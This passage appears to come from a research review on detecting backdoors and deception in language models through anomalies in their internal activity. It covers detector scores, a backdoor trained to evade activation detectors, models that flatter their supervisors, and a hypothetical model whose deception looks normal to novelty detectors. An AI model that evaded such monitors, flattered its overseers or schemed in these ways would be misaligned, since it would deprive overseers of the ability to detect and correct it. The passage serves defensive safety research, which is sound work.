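| A backdoor trained to evade detectors of internal activity | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These scores are impressive, but the test was easier than detecting a subtle lie. In the first two rows, the trigger always produced the same hostile sentence, which a simple text search would also have found. Keenan and colleagues report that the method also separated the two ways of answering in quirky models. That result is more relevant to deception because both kinds of answer look ordinary.

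Rare triggers were harder to defend against in image classifiers. On a scale where 0.5 means no net benefit, the method scored 0.93 when 5% of training images contained the trigger, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence. When only 0.1% contained it, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59. The method also needs much more computation than a distance score, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it only to check inputs that a simpler detector has already flagged.

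### When unusual processing is harmless, and harmful processing is usual

Filan (2023), introducing an interview with ARC researcher Mark Xu, names the link between anomalies and bad behaviour as a core problem. Johnston and colleagues' results show one side of this problem, since one detector flagged Bob's way of answering about as well when it made no difference to the answer as when it did. Bob's rule often gives the right answer, and they calculated AUROC separately for questions on which Alice and Bob agree. For Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, it was 0.828 on those questions and 0.790 on the ones where the two disagree.

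ARC raised the same objection to its own proposal. If nobody tried to rob the vault in the trusted cases, a clever new defence against a thief would be as unusual as tampering with the cameras. The detector would flag the inventive solutions that people might want from an advanced system. For some uses, ARC considers it acceptable to flag every such case and have people examine it. Otherwise, it suggests combining sensors. A camera and a pressure plate both register the diamond because it is there, whereas a thief has to fool each one separately, so a detector could look for a cause shared by the explanations of both readings. ARC had mostly put this idea on hold until it had a better account of explanations.

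The opposite problem occurs when a detector treats harmful processing as normal. Johnston and colleagues mention that current models learn to flatter people, possibly because flattery influences their supervisors without their noticing. The trusted examples would then contain flattery too, and a detector fitted to them would treat it as ordinary. Keenan and colleagues found that their method's performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the planted trigger. A habit that a model learned throughout training could affect a much larger share of the examples.

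Deception could look normal to a novelty detector if a model calculated from the start of training which answers would serve it best. The model would then use the same calculation to produce its honest answers, so the detector would have to pick up a change in the result of a familiar process. ARC hopes that explanations could separate honest answers from deceptive ones, but this has not been tested on a model that developed such behaviour by itself.

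ARC proposed a stricter test with planted behaviour, in which a detector's designers must commit to it before an opponent chooses how to plant the backdoor. SAIL-ON similarly separates designers from evaluators. In Johnston's and Keenan's language-model experiments, the same researchers planted the behaviour and tested the detectors.
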